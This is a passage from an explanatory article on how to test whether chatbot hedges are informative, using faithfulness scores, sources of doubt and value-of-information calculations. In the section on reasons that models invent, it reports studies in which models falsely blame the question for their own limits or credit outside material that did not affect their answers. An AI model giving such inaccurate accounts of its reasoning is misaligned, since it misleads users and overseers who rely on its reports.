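| 31 metres tall | 6 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The average gap is 0.17, so the reply scores 0.83. The new replies may well give different years for the lighthouse, but 1843 and 1846 both fit "the 1840s", so neither counts as a contradiction. The hedge on the designer is too strong, and the claim about the height should have a hedge. Moving "probably" from the designer to the height would reduce their gaps to 0.10 and 0 and raise the score to 0.97 without changing the number of hedges.

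In practice, a second language model does the scoring. Yona and colleagues (2024) reported a correlation of 0.97 between the model's confidence scores and scores based on their own labels. Decisiveness is harder to score, because readers differ over what hedge words mean.

### Why a score of 0.5 is a low bar

A simple average of faithfulness over many answers would give a high score to a model that is usually confident, even if it never hedges. The faithfulness of an unhedged answer equals its intrinsic confidence, so a model that never hedges and has an average confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9. The 2024 paper therefore introduced conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. Testers divide the answers into ten equal bands of intrinsic confidence, from 0–10% to 90–100%, average the faithfulness in each band, and then average the ten results with equal weight.

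A model that never hedges now scores about 0.05 in the lowest band, 0.95 in the highest, and 0.5 overall. The researchers therefore treat an overall score of 0.5 as a sign that a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence.

Wording unrelated to confidence can also score above 0.5. If a model attaches "probably", with a decisiveness of 0.70, to every answer, the gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.65 in the lowest confidence band, 0.05 in the two bands around 70%, and 0.25 in the highest. The average gap is 0.29, so this blanket hedge scores 0.71. Saying "it's fifty-fifty" every time scores 0.75, the highest score possible for any unvarying hedge. Mixing several hedges at random can't beat 0.75 either, because the result is an average of their separate scores. A cMFG of 0.5 does mean no relation for a model that never hedges, but only a score above 0.75 rules out a blanket hedge.

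Few models have come close to that. In the 2024 paper, versions of Gemini and GPT up to GPT-4 scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with no special instruction, because none of them hedged. Asking them to express doubt raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a set of questions about people and works that are often obscure. In the 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues, leading models score 0.5 to 0.7.

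Some newer figures use a revised version of the score. Many models have intrinsic confidence in a narrow range, which leaves some of the ten bands nearly empty and their averages unreliable. The revision covers only the range a model uses and puts equal numbers of answers in each band. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports revised scores of 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.61 for GPT-5, averaged over ten sets of questions. All three had instructions designed to make their hedges more faithful. Training has raised some small open models to about 0.83. Blanket hedges are still a problem under the revision, because a constant hedge at the middle of a narrow range can score higher than 0.75.

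A tester should therefore also check directly whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence. The 2024 paper plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of its best combinations of model and instruction and found only a weak correlation. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and plainly stated others that changed from one reply to the next.

### One word, several levels of confidence

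A low score might only show that a model uses hedge words differently from people. If a model's "perhaps" always went with 90% intrinsic confidence, most readers would misjudge it at first, but regular users could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined this possibility with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told each model to hedge in proportion to its doubt, with at most one hedge per sentence. They again measured intrinsic confidence by asking each question 20 more times. For every hedge that a model used at least ten times on a task, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences containing that hedge.

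The averages for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, show how much a word's meaning can change. SciQ consists of science exam questions, and the HaluEval task is to judge whether a given answer contains invented material.

| Hedge word | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
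| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

On SciQ, "possibly" accompanies far higher confidence than "probably" does on SimpleQA. The words also rank differently on SimpleQA, where "might" accompanies slightly higher confidence than "probably". A user who learned from science questions that this model's "possibly" is nearly always safe to trust would be badly misled on the other tasks.

Across the 13 models, the average confidence behind a word predicted the model's confidence on new questions from the same task with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different task, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26. For several models, the confidence behind a word was higher on tasks where the model was more accurate, so the word's meaning depends partly on how hard the questions are.

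Liu and Cohan also ranked each model's hedges by confidence and checked whether the order held from task to task, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation. At first the results looked good, with 0.68 or more for 11 of the 13 models. But these rankings included sentences with no hedge as if "no hedge" were another word. Leaving those sentences out changed the picture for most models:

| Model | Rank consistency with unhedged sentences | Rank consistency without them |
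|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

For every model in the table except Llama 3.3 70B and one other, most of the apparent order came from whether the model hedged at all. Its choice of hedge word added little that carried over to new tasks. This supports comparing errors in hedged and plain claims before trying to grade the hedge words.

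Even dividing sentences into hedged and unhedged can fail to separate low confidence from high. On SciQ, GPT-5's average confidence was 0.81 in sentences with "most likely" and 0.74 in sentences with no hedge. The mismatch can be larger in single answers. GPT-5 wrote "I'm not completely sure" before naming the writers of the first episode of *Lost*. Its confidence in that answer was 0.80, although it averaged 0.26 on the task when it used that phrase.

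The experiment tested short answers from models that were told to hedge, with step-by-step reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. It provides less evidence about the caveats chatbots add to long replies without being asked.

A model could use hedge words badly because it misjudges its own doubt, or because it can't match words to a level of doubt it knows. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tests only the second problem by supplying the doubt as numbers. It gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods, cancer and sightings of the northern lights. Each model had to choose one of seven fixed phrases for how likely the event was, and one of another seven for how certain the estimate was.

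On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for using stronger words for higher probabilities, and it chose the same word every time it saw the same input. On certainty, it was just as consistent but scored only 0.37, and no other model passed 0.40. All nine models relied on a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how tightly the estimates clustered. The score penalises models for leaving phrases unused, and GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57 with a different measure of spread, so the exact figure matters less than the pattern. Stating the relevant summary numbers in the prompt didn't help, which suggests that the difficulty lies in choosing the words.

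Checking that a model repeats the same hedge for the same input isn't enough to show the hedge is informative. A model that answers "somewhat certain" every time is perfectly consistent, but its hedge has a likelihood ratio of 1 because it is just as common on right answers as on wrong ones.

### Consistent and wrong

The main objection to faithful uncertainty is that a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. Gemma gave the same wrong birth year for Harold Urey in all 20 replies, so its intrinsic confidence was 1. Stating that year without a hedge would get a perfect faithfulness score, and adding "probably" would lower it. A chatbot that had memorized last year's timetable could also score perfectly while repeating an outdated 22:40.

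Yona and colleagues accept this. They call such cases "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. They still think faithfulness is worth pursuing because it is achievable. To hedge faithfully, a model only has to detect how settled its own answer is, but to avoid every error, it would have to identify which of its settled answers are false.

How much the objection matters depends on how well consistency predicts truth, and on factual questions it does so fairly well. According to the same paper, one method that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning had an average discrimination score of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. A hedge that followed this signal exactly would separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the signal does, but no better. Faithful hedges should therefore usually pass the first test on such questions.

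A model has less reason to be confident on harder problems. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They stopped at individual steps, had the model continue ten times from the same point, and counted how often the new continuation agreed with the original step. QwQ-32B answered 46.7% of a set of graduate-level questions correctly and 11.2% of a set of expert questions. Its average consistency was 0.70 on both, so the consistency scores did not reflect the fourfold difference in accuracy. Consistency was measured on steps and accuracy on final answers, so a single bad step among many sound ones could explain some of the mismatch.

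The study also casts doubt on the idea that a model has a single intrinsic confidence for its wording to match. Besides repeated sampling, the researchers estimated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to each word it produced and from its internal activity. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the word-probability estimate but only 0.10 with the repeated-sampling estimate. The same text can therefore look fairly faithful to the model's confidence or almost unrelated to it, depending on the method. Testers who report a faithfulness score should say how they estimated confidence.

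Gani and colleagues also found that cautious wording can increase without a fall in internal confidence. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long examples of reasoning. On the graduate-level questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 as the text filled with hesitation and self-correction, while the estimate of confidence from internal activity rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Phrases of doubt in a model's visible reasoning are therefore poor evidence of low internal confidence.

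These results suggest using an answer key wherever one exists, even if it covers only some of the questions, and repeated sampling for the rest. Sampling can reveal plain claims that change from one sample to the next and hedged claims that stay the same. It can't reveal errors that the model repeats every time, so the tester also has to check a fair number of the plain, stable answers against an outside source. Even if 100 such answers all prove right, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, three times the rate for plain answers in the timetable example.

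## Second test: does the hedge say where the doubt comes from?

Suppose a chatbot says it is 60% sure of an answer, and 12 of 20 repeated replies agree with it. The figure matches the model's intrinsic confidence, but it doesn't tell the reader what to do, because very different situations can produce it:

- A traveller asks when the last Sunday train leaves, and the model has learned too little about the line. Twelve replies say 22:40 and eight give other times.
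- The town has two stations, and the traveller didn't say which. Twelve replies assume the central station, eight assume the harbour, and each gives the right time for its own station.
- The traveller asks for a good café near the station. Twelve replies name the same one, and the other eight name places that are just as good.

A timetable would supply the missing time, and a word from the traveller would settle which station. The café needs no checking at all.

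Yona and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that a single confidence score is not enough for precise hedging. A model also has to identify why it is unsure and choose wording to match, such as "It depends on what you meant by X" or "I do not recall X". They count doubt about how the model is supposed to behave as one possible reason. A model may say "Please see a doctor" because of that kind of doubt, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the medical evidence is weak.

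### Sources of doubt and their remedies

| Source of the doubt | Remedy | Example hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Look it up, or defer to someone who knows | "I don't know the Sunday times for this line, but the operator's timetable lists them." |
| Ambiguous question | Ask the user | "Do you mean the central station or the harbour?" |
| Several acceptable answers | Offer alternatives | "The Anchor is a good choice, and so are the Mill and Rosa's." |
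| Outdated information | Check what has changed since a given date | "The fare was £8.40 last spring." |
| Disagreement among experts | Set out the positions and the evidence for each | "Historians disagree: the parish records name Reeve, but the builder's letters name his partner." |
| Limited reasoning ability | Take more steps, or use a better tool | "I added up four connections and may have slipped, so check the total in a journey planner." |

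The last row comes from *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). A model can have every fact it needs and still fail to work out the answer, in which case another document won't help.

Outdated information has its own row because the model may show no doubt. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model as storing facts as they stood at the latest date in its training data. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model relied on older, less protective US limits. It didn't mention that the European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024, or that its own information might be old.

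A model can give an outdated answer even when it has learned the new fact. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's administrative map, which the government redrew in 2025. On changes the models had learned about, 12 of 16 still gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt contained no date. Mentioning the reform could bring out the new answer. In such cases, "My information may be out of date" would point the user to the right remedy, but it would wrongly suggest that the model hadn't learned about the change.

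When the doubt comes from disagreement among experts, looking up one more source may only add another opinion. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* that fact-checkers have to weigh conflicting sources. They can't tell from "I am 73% confident" which passages conflict.

### 539 questions, each asked three ways

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built a set of questions to study three of these sources separately: missing knowledge, several acceptable answers and ambiguity. They started with 592 questions that each had a list of right answers, and GPT-5 rewrote each one in three ways:

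1. For a single-answer question, the researchers picked one right answer at random, and GPT-5 added enough detail to rule out the others. Any doubt should then come from what the model knows.
2. For a question with several acceptable answers, GPT-5 asked for any one item on the list. A question about the two main factions in the English Civil War became "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
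3. For an ambiguous question, GPT-5 took the single-answer version and removed a detail it couldn't do without. In one example from its instructions, an Indo-Aryan language of the Jammu region becomes one "mainly spoken in that region". The right response is to ask which region.

Graduate students then checked every question, using web searches for the facts, and edited or rejected the faulty ones. Ambiguous questions were the hardest to produce. The students accepted only 348 of them without edits, compared with 543 of the questions with several answers. GPT-5 tended to remove so much that only "Who said that?" was left, or so little that the question was still clear. Discarding every set with a rejected question left 539 triplets, or 1,617 questions.

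The researchers put them to four open-weight models and GPT-4.1.

| Model | Right, single answer | Right, several acceptable answers | Asked for clarification when the question was ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 76.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.7% | 70.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.5% | 84.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 91.8% | 0.0% |

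Of the models' 2,695 replies to ambiguous questions, 23 contained a request for clarification. Nearly all the others gave an answer based on one meaning, as if the question were clear. None of the replies from GPT-4.1, the most knowledgeable of the models, contained a request for clarification.

The prompt explains part of this result. It required only the answer, in one short sentence, which left little room for a question. The graders also counted a reply that both asked a question and gave an answer as an answer. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when it can reply freely.

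Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, and found a similar pattern. Typically, more than 95% of replies contained an answer. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Yet when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones.

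The word "knowing" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the result, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. If a model flagged 70% of ambiguous questions and 60% of clear ones, the likelihood ratio of its flag would be less than 1.2, making the flag close to a blanket hedge. When given relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often.

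### Why repeated answers can mislead

The first test used resampling to estimate a model's confidence. Goloburda and colleagues' results show where that estimate goes wrong.

Suppose a model is asked for an example of an animal that lives in the desert. If it knows *N* suitable animals and is equally likely to name any of them, each has a probability of 1/*N*, and the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, a standard measure of uncertainty, is log *N*. By this measure, a model that knows ten desert animals looks less certain than one that knows only the camel, although it is less likely to be stuck for an answer. Methods that count agreement between replies make the same mistake, because two replies from the better-informed model will match only one time in ten.

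Ambiguity causes the opposite error. If the model always assumes that the traveller means the central station, all 20 replies give 22:40, and the answer looks certain even though it is wrong for someone at the harbour.

Goloburda and colleagues compared 16 ways of measuring uncertainty by how well each picked out bad answers to reject. A score of 1 is as good as possible, and 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random. For ambiguous questions, any reply that committed to an answer counted as bad. These are the averages over the five models for three of the methods:

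| Measure | Single-answer questions | Questions with several acceptable answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated replies | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Probability of the answer's wording | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Confidence the model states as a number | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

On average, all 16 measures did worse when there was a source of doubt besides missing knowledge, but results varied by model. For Qwen, agreement among replies worked slightly better on questions with several answers, and GPT-4.1's stated confidence still worked well on them.

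The faithfulness score counts only contradictory replies, which partly corrects for acceptable variety, since "camel" and "fennec fox" can both be right. This doesn't help with ambiguity if every reply interprets the question in the same way, so the tester has to read the question and look for a second meaning.

When replies do disagree, their content can show why. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, give the example of a model asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some replies name Robert Borden and mention that he served until July, while others name Arthur Meighen and mention that he took office in July. Both answers are correct for part of the year, so the doubt comes only from the ambiguity of "in 1920". Answering "Borden until July, then Meighen" resolves that ambiguity, whereas a hedge such as "probably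 Meighen" would hide it.

### Reasons that models invent

A hedge that gives a reason for the doubt looks more informative than one that doesn't, but the reason may be wrong. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, without access to the web or other tools, on more than 3,500 questions. A model could answer, attribute its doubt to an unclear or incomplete question, or attribute it to its own limits. The researchers counted the model's own limits as the right explanation whenever the question had an answer and the model failed to find it.

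One question was which joke someone had removed from the Wikipedia page "Dragon" on a leap day before 2008. The question is clear and the page's edit history could settle it, but models that didn't know the answer often called the question vague or unverifiable. They also made the reverse mistake. When asked what people born deaf hear when they think, one model said it lacked access to current studies, although the researchers classed the question as having no single objective answer.

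Most models recognised flawed questions better than their own limits. On questions that required factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 for identifying flawed questions and 29 for its own limits. GPT-4o scored 78 and 67. The scores for limits also fall when a model gives a wrong answer, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model gave a false reason for its doubt. On hard mathematics, a version of Qwen3 that reasons at length scored 0 for recognising its limits, compared with 85 for the version that doesn't, although both solved about 80% of the problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason come to expect a solution, and conclude that the question is flawed when they can't find one.

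Liu, Peng and colleagues found the same tendency in six models from 2024 and earlier. The models had to decide whether they needed another document, a clarification from the user or more reasoning. The best model chose correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4o 49%. A model that always blamed the question would have scored 38%. Llama 3 70B came close to doing this, identifying 97% of the ambiguous questions but only 2% of the cases where its own ability was the problem. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York, but the model has been given a document about classes in London. The model may ask whether the user means London instead of looking for a better document.

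According to the paper, the question the model would ask next can also help identify the source of the doubt. If that question has one factual answer, someone can look up the answer. If several answers would be acceptable, only the user can choose. If it just rephrases the original question, the model probably hasn't understood the problem and needs to reason further.

Free-text explanations can be unreliable too. Sun and colleagues asked three models to check claims against two pieces of evidence and explain what made them uncertain. They then inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the text, measured how much each one changed the model's uncertainty, and noted whether the explanation mentioned it. Accurate explanations would mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. With ordinary prompting, they mentioned influential words less often, by 3 to 13 percentage points.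 Pointing the models to specific agreements and conflicts in the evidence largely reversed this, and human judges found the resulting explanations more helpful. However, adding a random adjective is a small change, and even the improved correlations between a word's influence and its mention in the explanation were only about 0.1 at best.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found a related problem in more recent models. No frontier model accurately reported which outside information had influenced its answer across the kinds of information tested. The small model Qwen3-8B credited material such as tool results in about half of the cases where that material had made no difference to its answer.

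Some of these explanations are good. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studied models that help a person place pieces by following instructions. Almost all of their clarifying questions named the piece they might confuse, and fewer than 1% of the replies were generic hedges. The task probably makes this easier, because the possible sources of confusion are all in view.

### Checking the reason in answer C

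The source of doubt named in a hedge may be invented, so the tester should remove it and see whether the hedge goes away. This means supplying the fact if the stated source is a missing fact, or clarifying the question if it is an ambiguous question.

Answer C says "22:40 under the timetable valid until 14 December, but I have not seen the next one". Suppose an editor wants to know whether to trust that reason. The check takes four steps:

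1. Look up the expiry date. If the current timetable runs until March, the stated reason is false and the check can stop there.
2. Paste the new timetable into a fresh chat and ask for the last train on the Sunday before Christmas. If the missing timetable was the source of the doubt, the chatbot should now read off the time, say 22:15, and stop warning about a timetable it hasn't seen.
3. In another fresh chat, paste a document of similar length that doesn't contain the answer, such as the new list of fares. The hedge should stay. If it disappears, the chatbot may drop its caution whenever it receives a document.
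4. Repeat both versions several times, because a single reply may include or omit a hedge by chance.

The fares list matters because almost any help can reduce a model's uncertainty. Nan and colleagues used one model to classify the cause of conflict among ten replies from another as ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. They then clarified the questions and sampled new replies. For Llama 3 8B, uncertainty fell by 37% where the diagnosis was ambiguity and by 24% where it was missing knowledge. The difference supports the diagnoses, but clarification also helped where the diagnosis was missing knowledge. For GPT-3.5 on a set of school science questions, the reductions were 28% and 24%, which barely distinguishes the two diagnoses.

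They also supplied missing knowledge. The diagnosing model named the fact or concept that seemed to be missing, and a web search provided a short passage about it. On difficult physics questions where GPT-4o had been uncertain, its accuracy rose from 30% to 72% and its uncertainty fell by 47%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose only from 39% to 43%.

A hedge that remains after the check isn't necessarily dishonest, because the doubt may have more than one source. Nan and colleagues inspected 40 of the physics and chemistry questions by hand and found that the models still got 23 wrong after receiving the extra knowledge, usually because of faulty logic or calculation. If C's journey involved three changes, the chatbot might reasonably remain unsure of the total time even with the new timetable, but it should then give the changes, rather than the timetable, as the reason.

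"I have not seen the next one" is also a claim about the model's own training data, and such claims are unreliable. *LLMLagBench* notes that models may give too early a date for the end of their knowledge while inventing events from long after it. Published cutoff dates aren't always available, since *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists none for DeepSeek-V3.2. The editor can test the claim by asking for the last train "under the timetable that starts after 14 December" without supplying the timetable. If the chatbot repeatedly gives the correct new times for several routes, it has probably seen that timetable and was using the old one by default, as the models did with Vietnam's map.

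The check works best for missing facts, outdated information and ambiguous questions. It works less well for a real dispute among historians, because no single document will settle it. If a hedge says that experts disagree, the editor should ask who they are and confirm that they hold those views.

### When "I'm not sure" is enough

A hedge that gives no reason can still be informative. If every hedge in the first test's timetable example had said only "I'm not sure", the hedges would have separated right answers from wrong ones just as well. A traveller could still check the hedged times and rely on the others.

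Yona and colleagues also see value in a plain statement of doubt. If "I am uncertain" reliably means that the model might give a conflicting answer next time, readers can act on it without knowing the cause. A hedge that fails the second test may therefore still be informative.

A hedge that names the source of the doubt keeps the reader from checking the wrong thing. A traveller who hears only "22:40, but I'm not sure" will probably look up 22:40 in the timetable, find it under the central station and feel reassured. If the AI was unsure which station they meant, and they are leaving from the harbour, they will miss their train. Whether the AI should first ask which station they mean depends on how much trouble the question would cause them, which the third test covers.

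A false reason can be worse than none, because it makes the reader more confident in the wrong remedy. The Wikipedia user who is told that the question is vague will try to rephrase it, when the answer is in the page's edit history. Developers who train models to give reasons therefore need to reward correct reasons, not just any reason. Ren and colleagues did this with mathematics problems, some of them too hard for the model and others missing a condition. A small Qwen model's score for recognising its own limits rose from 19 to 61 on reasoning questions and from 36 to 54 on factual ones, while its accuracy hardly changed.

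Asking a model to explain its doubt doesn't necessarily make it decline more questions. On one set of difficult questions, Ren and colleagues compared a prompt that allowed "I don't know" with one that required the model to name the source of its doubt. The two models they examined declined about equally often under both. An editor can therefore ask a chatbot to explain its hedges and treat each explanation as a lead to check.

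## Third test: does the hedge change what the reader should do?

A traveller who sees a hedge on a train time can look the train up, leave earlier, or ignore the hedge and turn up at 22:40. If the hedge doesn't change which choice is best, it is no use to this traveller, even if it is accurate and names the source of the doubt. Decision theorists can calculate how useful a hedge is.

### What a hedge is worth in euros

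Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information value theory* (1966) are the classic sources for the value of information. Howard's idea was to consider probabilities and economic consequences together, which makes it possible to put a number on the reduction of any uncertainty. The calculation is a subtraction:

value of information = expected cost of the best action chosen before the signal − expected cost of the best actions chosen after it

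In symbols, with *a* for the action, *ω* for the unknown fact and *s* for the signal:

V = min over *a* of E[cost(*a*, *ω*)] − E over *s* of { min over *a* of E[cost(*a*, *ω*) | *s*] }

E is a probability-weighted average. In the first half, the reader must use the same action in every case, while in the second they can choose a different action for each signal. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that the result can't be negative for a reader who uses the signal as well as possible, because such a reader can always ignore it.

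For the timetable chatbot of the first test, which hedged a fifth of its answers, the error rate was 21% for hedged answers and 1% for plain ones. Suppose that checking a time costs the traveller 2 euros' worth of effort and always gives the right time. An unchecked wrong time means a missed train, which costs 80 euros for a taxi. The traveller has three sensible policies:

| Policy | Calculation | Average cost per question |
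|---|---|---|
| Never check | 5% × €80 | €4.00 |
| Always check | €2 | €2.00 |
| Check only hedged answers | 20% × €2 + 80% × 1% × €80 | €1.04 |

Without hedges, the traveller can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong and does best to check them all, at a cost of 2.00 euros per question. With the chatbot's hedges, the cost falls to 1.04 euros, a saving of 0.96. If the chatbot hedged every wrong answer and no others, the cost would fall to 0.10 euros, a saving of 1.90. Its hedges therefore save the traveller about half of what perfect hedges would.

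If the chatbot hedges every answer, each one has a 5% chance of being wrong. The best policy is still to check them all and the cost is still 2.00 euros, so the blanket hedge is worth nothing.

The exception is a traveller who believes the chatbot is never wrong and so never checks, at a cost of 4.00 euros per question. A blanket warning that persuades this traveller to check every time saves 2.00 euros of that. But the traveller only has to learn the overall error rate once, so a single notice that one answer in 20 is wrong would be enough. Repeating it under every timetable answer adds nothing.

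### Accurate hedges that change nothing

Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of checking. If an error costs 80 euros and a check costs 2, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2.5% (2 ÷ 80). The hedge is useful because the chance of error is 21% for hedged answers and 1% for the others, so only the hedged answers are worth checking.

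The chance of error that justifies checking depends on how much a missed train costs. If it costs less than about 9.50 euros, even a 21% chance doesn't justify checking. If it costs more than 200 euros, even a 1% chance does. In both cases the traveller should treat hedged and plain answers alike, so the hedge has no value even though it is accurate.

| Cost of a missed train | Never check | Always check | Check only hedged answers | Value of the hedge |
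|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | €0.25 | €2.00 | €0.44 | €0.00 |
| €20 | €1.00 | €2.00 | €0.56 | €0.44 |
| €40 | €2.00 | €2.00 | €0.72 | €1.28 |
| €80 | €4.00 | €2.00 | €1.04 | €0.96 |
| €150 | €7.50 | €2.00 | €1.60 | €0.40 |
| €250 | €12.50 | €2.00 | €2.40 | €0.00 |

The hedge is most useful when missing the train costs 40 euros, because without it the traveller would do equally well on average by always checking or never checking. If missing the train costs only 5 euros, perhaps because another leaves soon, the traveller can ignore the hedge. If it costs 250 euros, say because the traveller has a flight to catch, trusting even the plain answers costs more on average than checking every answer.

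So finding that a hedge makes no difference to one reader does not show that it is empty. The timetable chatbot's hedge is useless at both ends of the table but useful in between, unlike a blanket hedge, which is useless in every row.

A hedge that passes the second test can also make checking cheaper. If it names the document to look in, and checking a hedged answer then costs 0.50 euros instead of 2, the traveller with 80 euros at stake saves another 0.30 euros per question.

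The time in answer C applies only to the timetable valid until 14 December. A chatbot could truthfully attach that condition to every answer about the line, and travellers could still use it because they know their own dates, so counting hedges would not measure its value. If a fifth of them travel after the change and face a 21% chance of a wrong time, while the rest face 1%, the condition is worth the same 0.96 euros per question.

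### What the reader already knows

These figures assume that the traveller has no other information. Amin and colleagues call the gain over what a person already knows the marginal value of the information, and argue that this is the relevant measure for AI assistance:

marginal value of the hedge = value of the hedge and existing knowledge together − value of existing knowledge alone

A railway worker who knows exactly which times have changed gains nothing from an accurate hedge about those times. But a hedge can also be more useful when combined with what the reader already knows than it is on its own. Amin and colleagues give the example of a very rare disease that a doctor will treat only above a certain probability. The doctor's observations and the AI's assessment may reach that probability together when neither is enough alone.

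The same can happen at the station. A traveller who would lose only 5 euros should check only when the chance of error is above 40%. A hedge alone raises it from 5% to 21%, so the traveller shouldn't check. Suppose there is also a notice about engineering works, and such notices are three times as common when the chatbot is wrong as when it is right, whether or not it hedges. The notice alone raises the chance of error to about 14%. With both, it is about 44%, and the traveller should check.

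*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on AI predictions. The researchers asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with help from one of two AI models. The models were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The researchers had made two features of the houses hard for people to interpret, and only one model used them. People's average error fell by 6.24 percentage points with that model and by 5.96 with the other. The difference is small, even though the task was built to favour the model that used those features.

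Extra information can even make decisions worse. In Amin and colleagues' mathematical model, this happens in some cases when people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own evidence although the two overlap. A traveller who remembers 22:40 from an old timetable may take a chatbot's unhedged "22:40" as confirmation, although the chatbot learned it from the same timetable. A hedge naming the timetable could prevent this double counting. Experiments are needed to test whether real readers use hedges as well as the calculation assumes.

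### When one hedge is better for every decision

The value of a hedge depends on the stakes, so it would be useful to know when one way of hedging is at least as good as another for everybody. The mathematician David Blackwell found the condition. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) uses a definition from three other mathematicians: one experiment is more informative than another if, for every decision, it lets people achieve any expected losses that the other allows. An experiment here is anything whose outcome depends partly on the truth, including a chatbot's choice to hedge.

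Garbling a signal means scrambling it by a random procedure that does not depend on the truth. Blackwell's condition is that signal P is at least as useful as signal Q for every decision if and only if some garbling of P produces Q. The 1951 paper proved this equivalence for two possible states of the world and left the general case open. Others then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof without that restriction.

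Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes the condition as a matrix equation, PM = Q. Each row of P gives the probabilities of the signals in one state of the world, and M describes the garbling. Suppose a travel app shows the chatbot's answers but deletes half the hedges at random to save space:

| | Hedge, original | Plain, original | Hedge, in the app | Plain, in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
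| Answer is wrong | 84% | 16% | 42% | 58% |
| Answer is right | 16.6% | 83.4% | 8.3% | 91.7% |

Here M turns half of the hedged answers into plain ones and leaves plain answers unchanged. The app's hedged answers are still wrong 21% of the time, but the error rate for its plain answers rises from 1% to 3.2%. A traveller with 80 euros at stake should check any answer with an error rate above 2.5%. That now means checking every answer, so the remaining hedges are worth nothing to this traveller. With 40 euros at stake, the value of the hedges falls from 1.28 to 0.64 euros. By Blackwell's theorem, deleting hedges this way cannot help a reader who uses them well, whatever the stakes.

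A blanket hedge is the extreme case of garbling, because it replaces every signal with the same one. Merging "possibly" and "probably" into "may" is a milder case, and it loses information only if the claims marked with each word had different error rates.

Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. For example, two chatbots might each get 50 of 1,000 answers wrong. The sparing one hedges only 20 answers, all of them wrong, while the cautious one hedges 400, including all 50 wrong ones.

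| Cost of a missed train | Value of the sparing chatbot's hedges | Value of the cautious chatbot's hedges |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | €0.36 | €0.20 |
| €80 | €0.00 | €1.20 |

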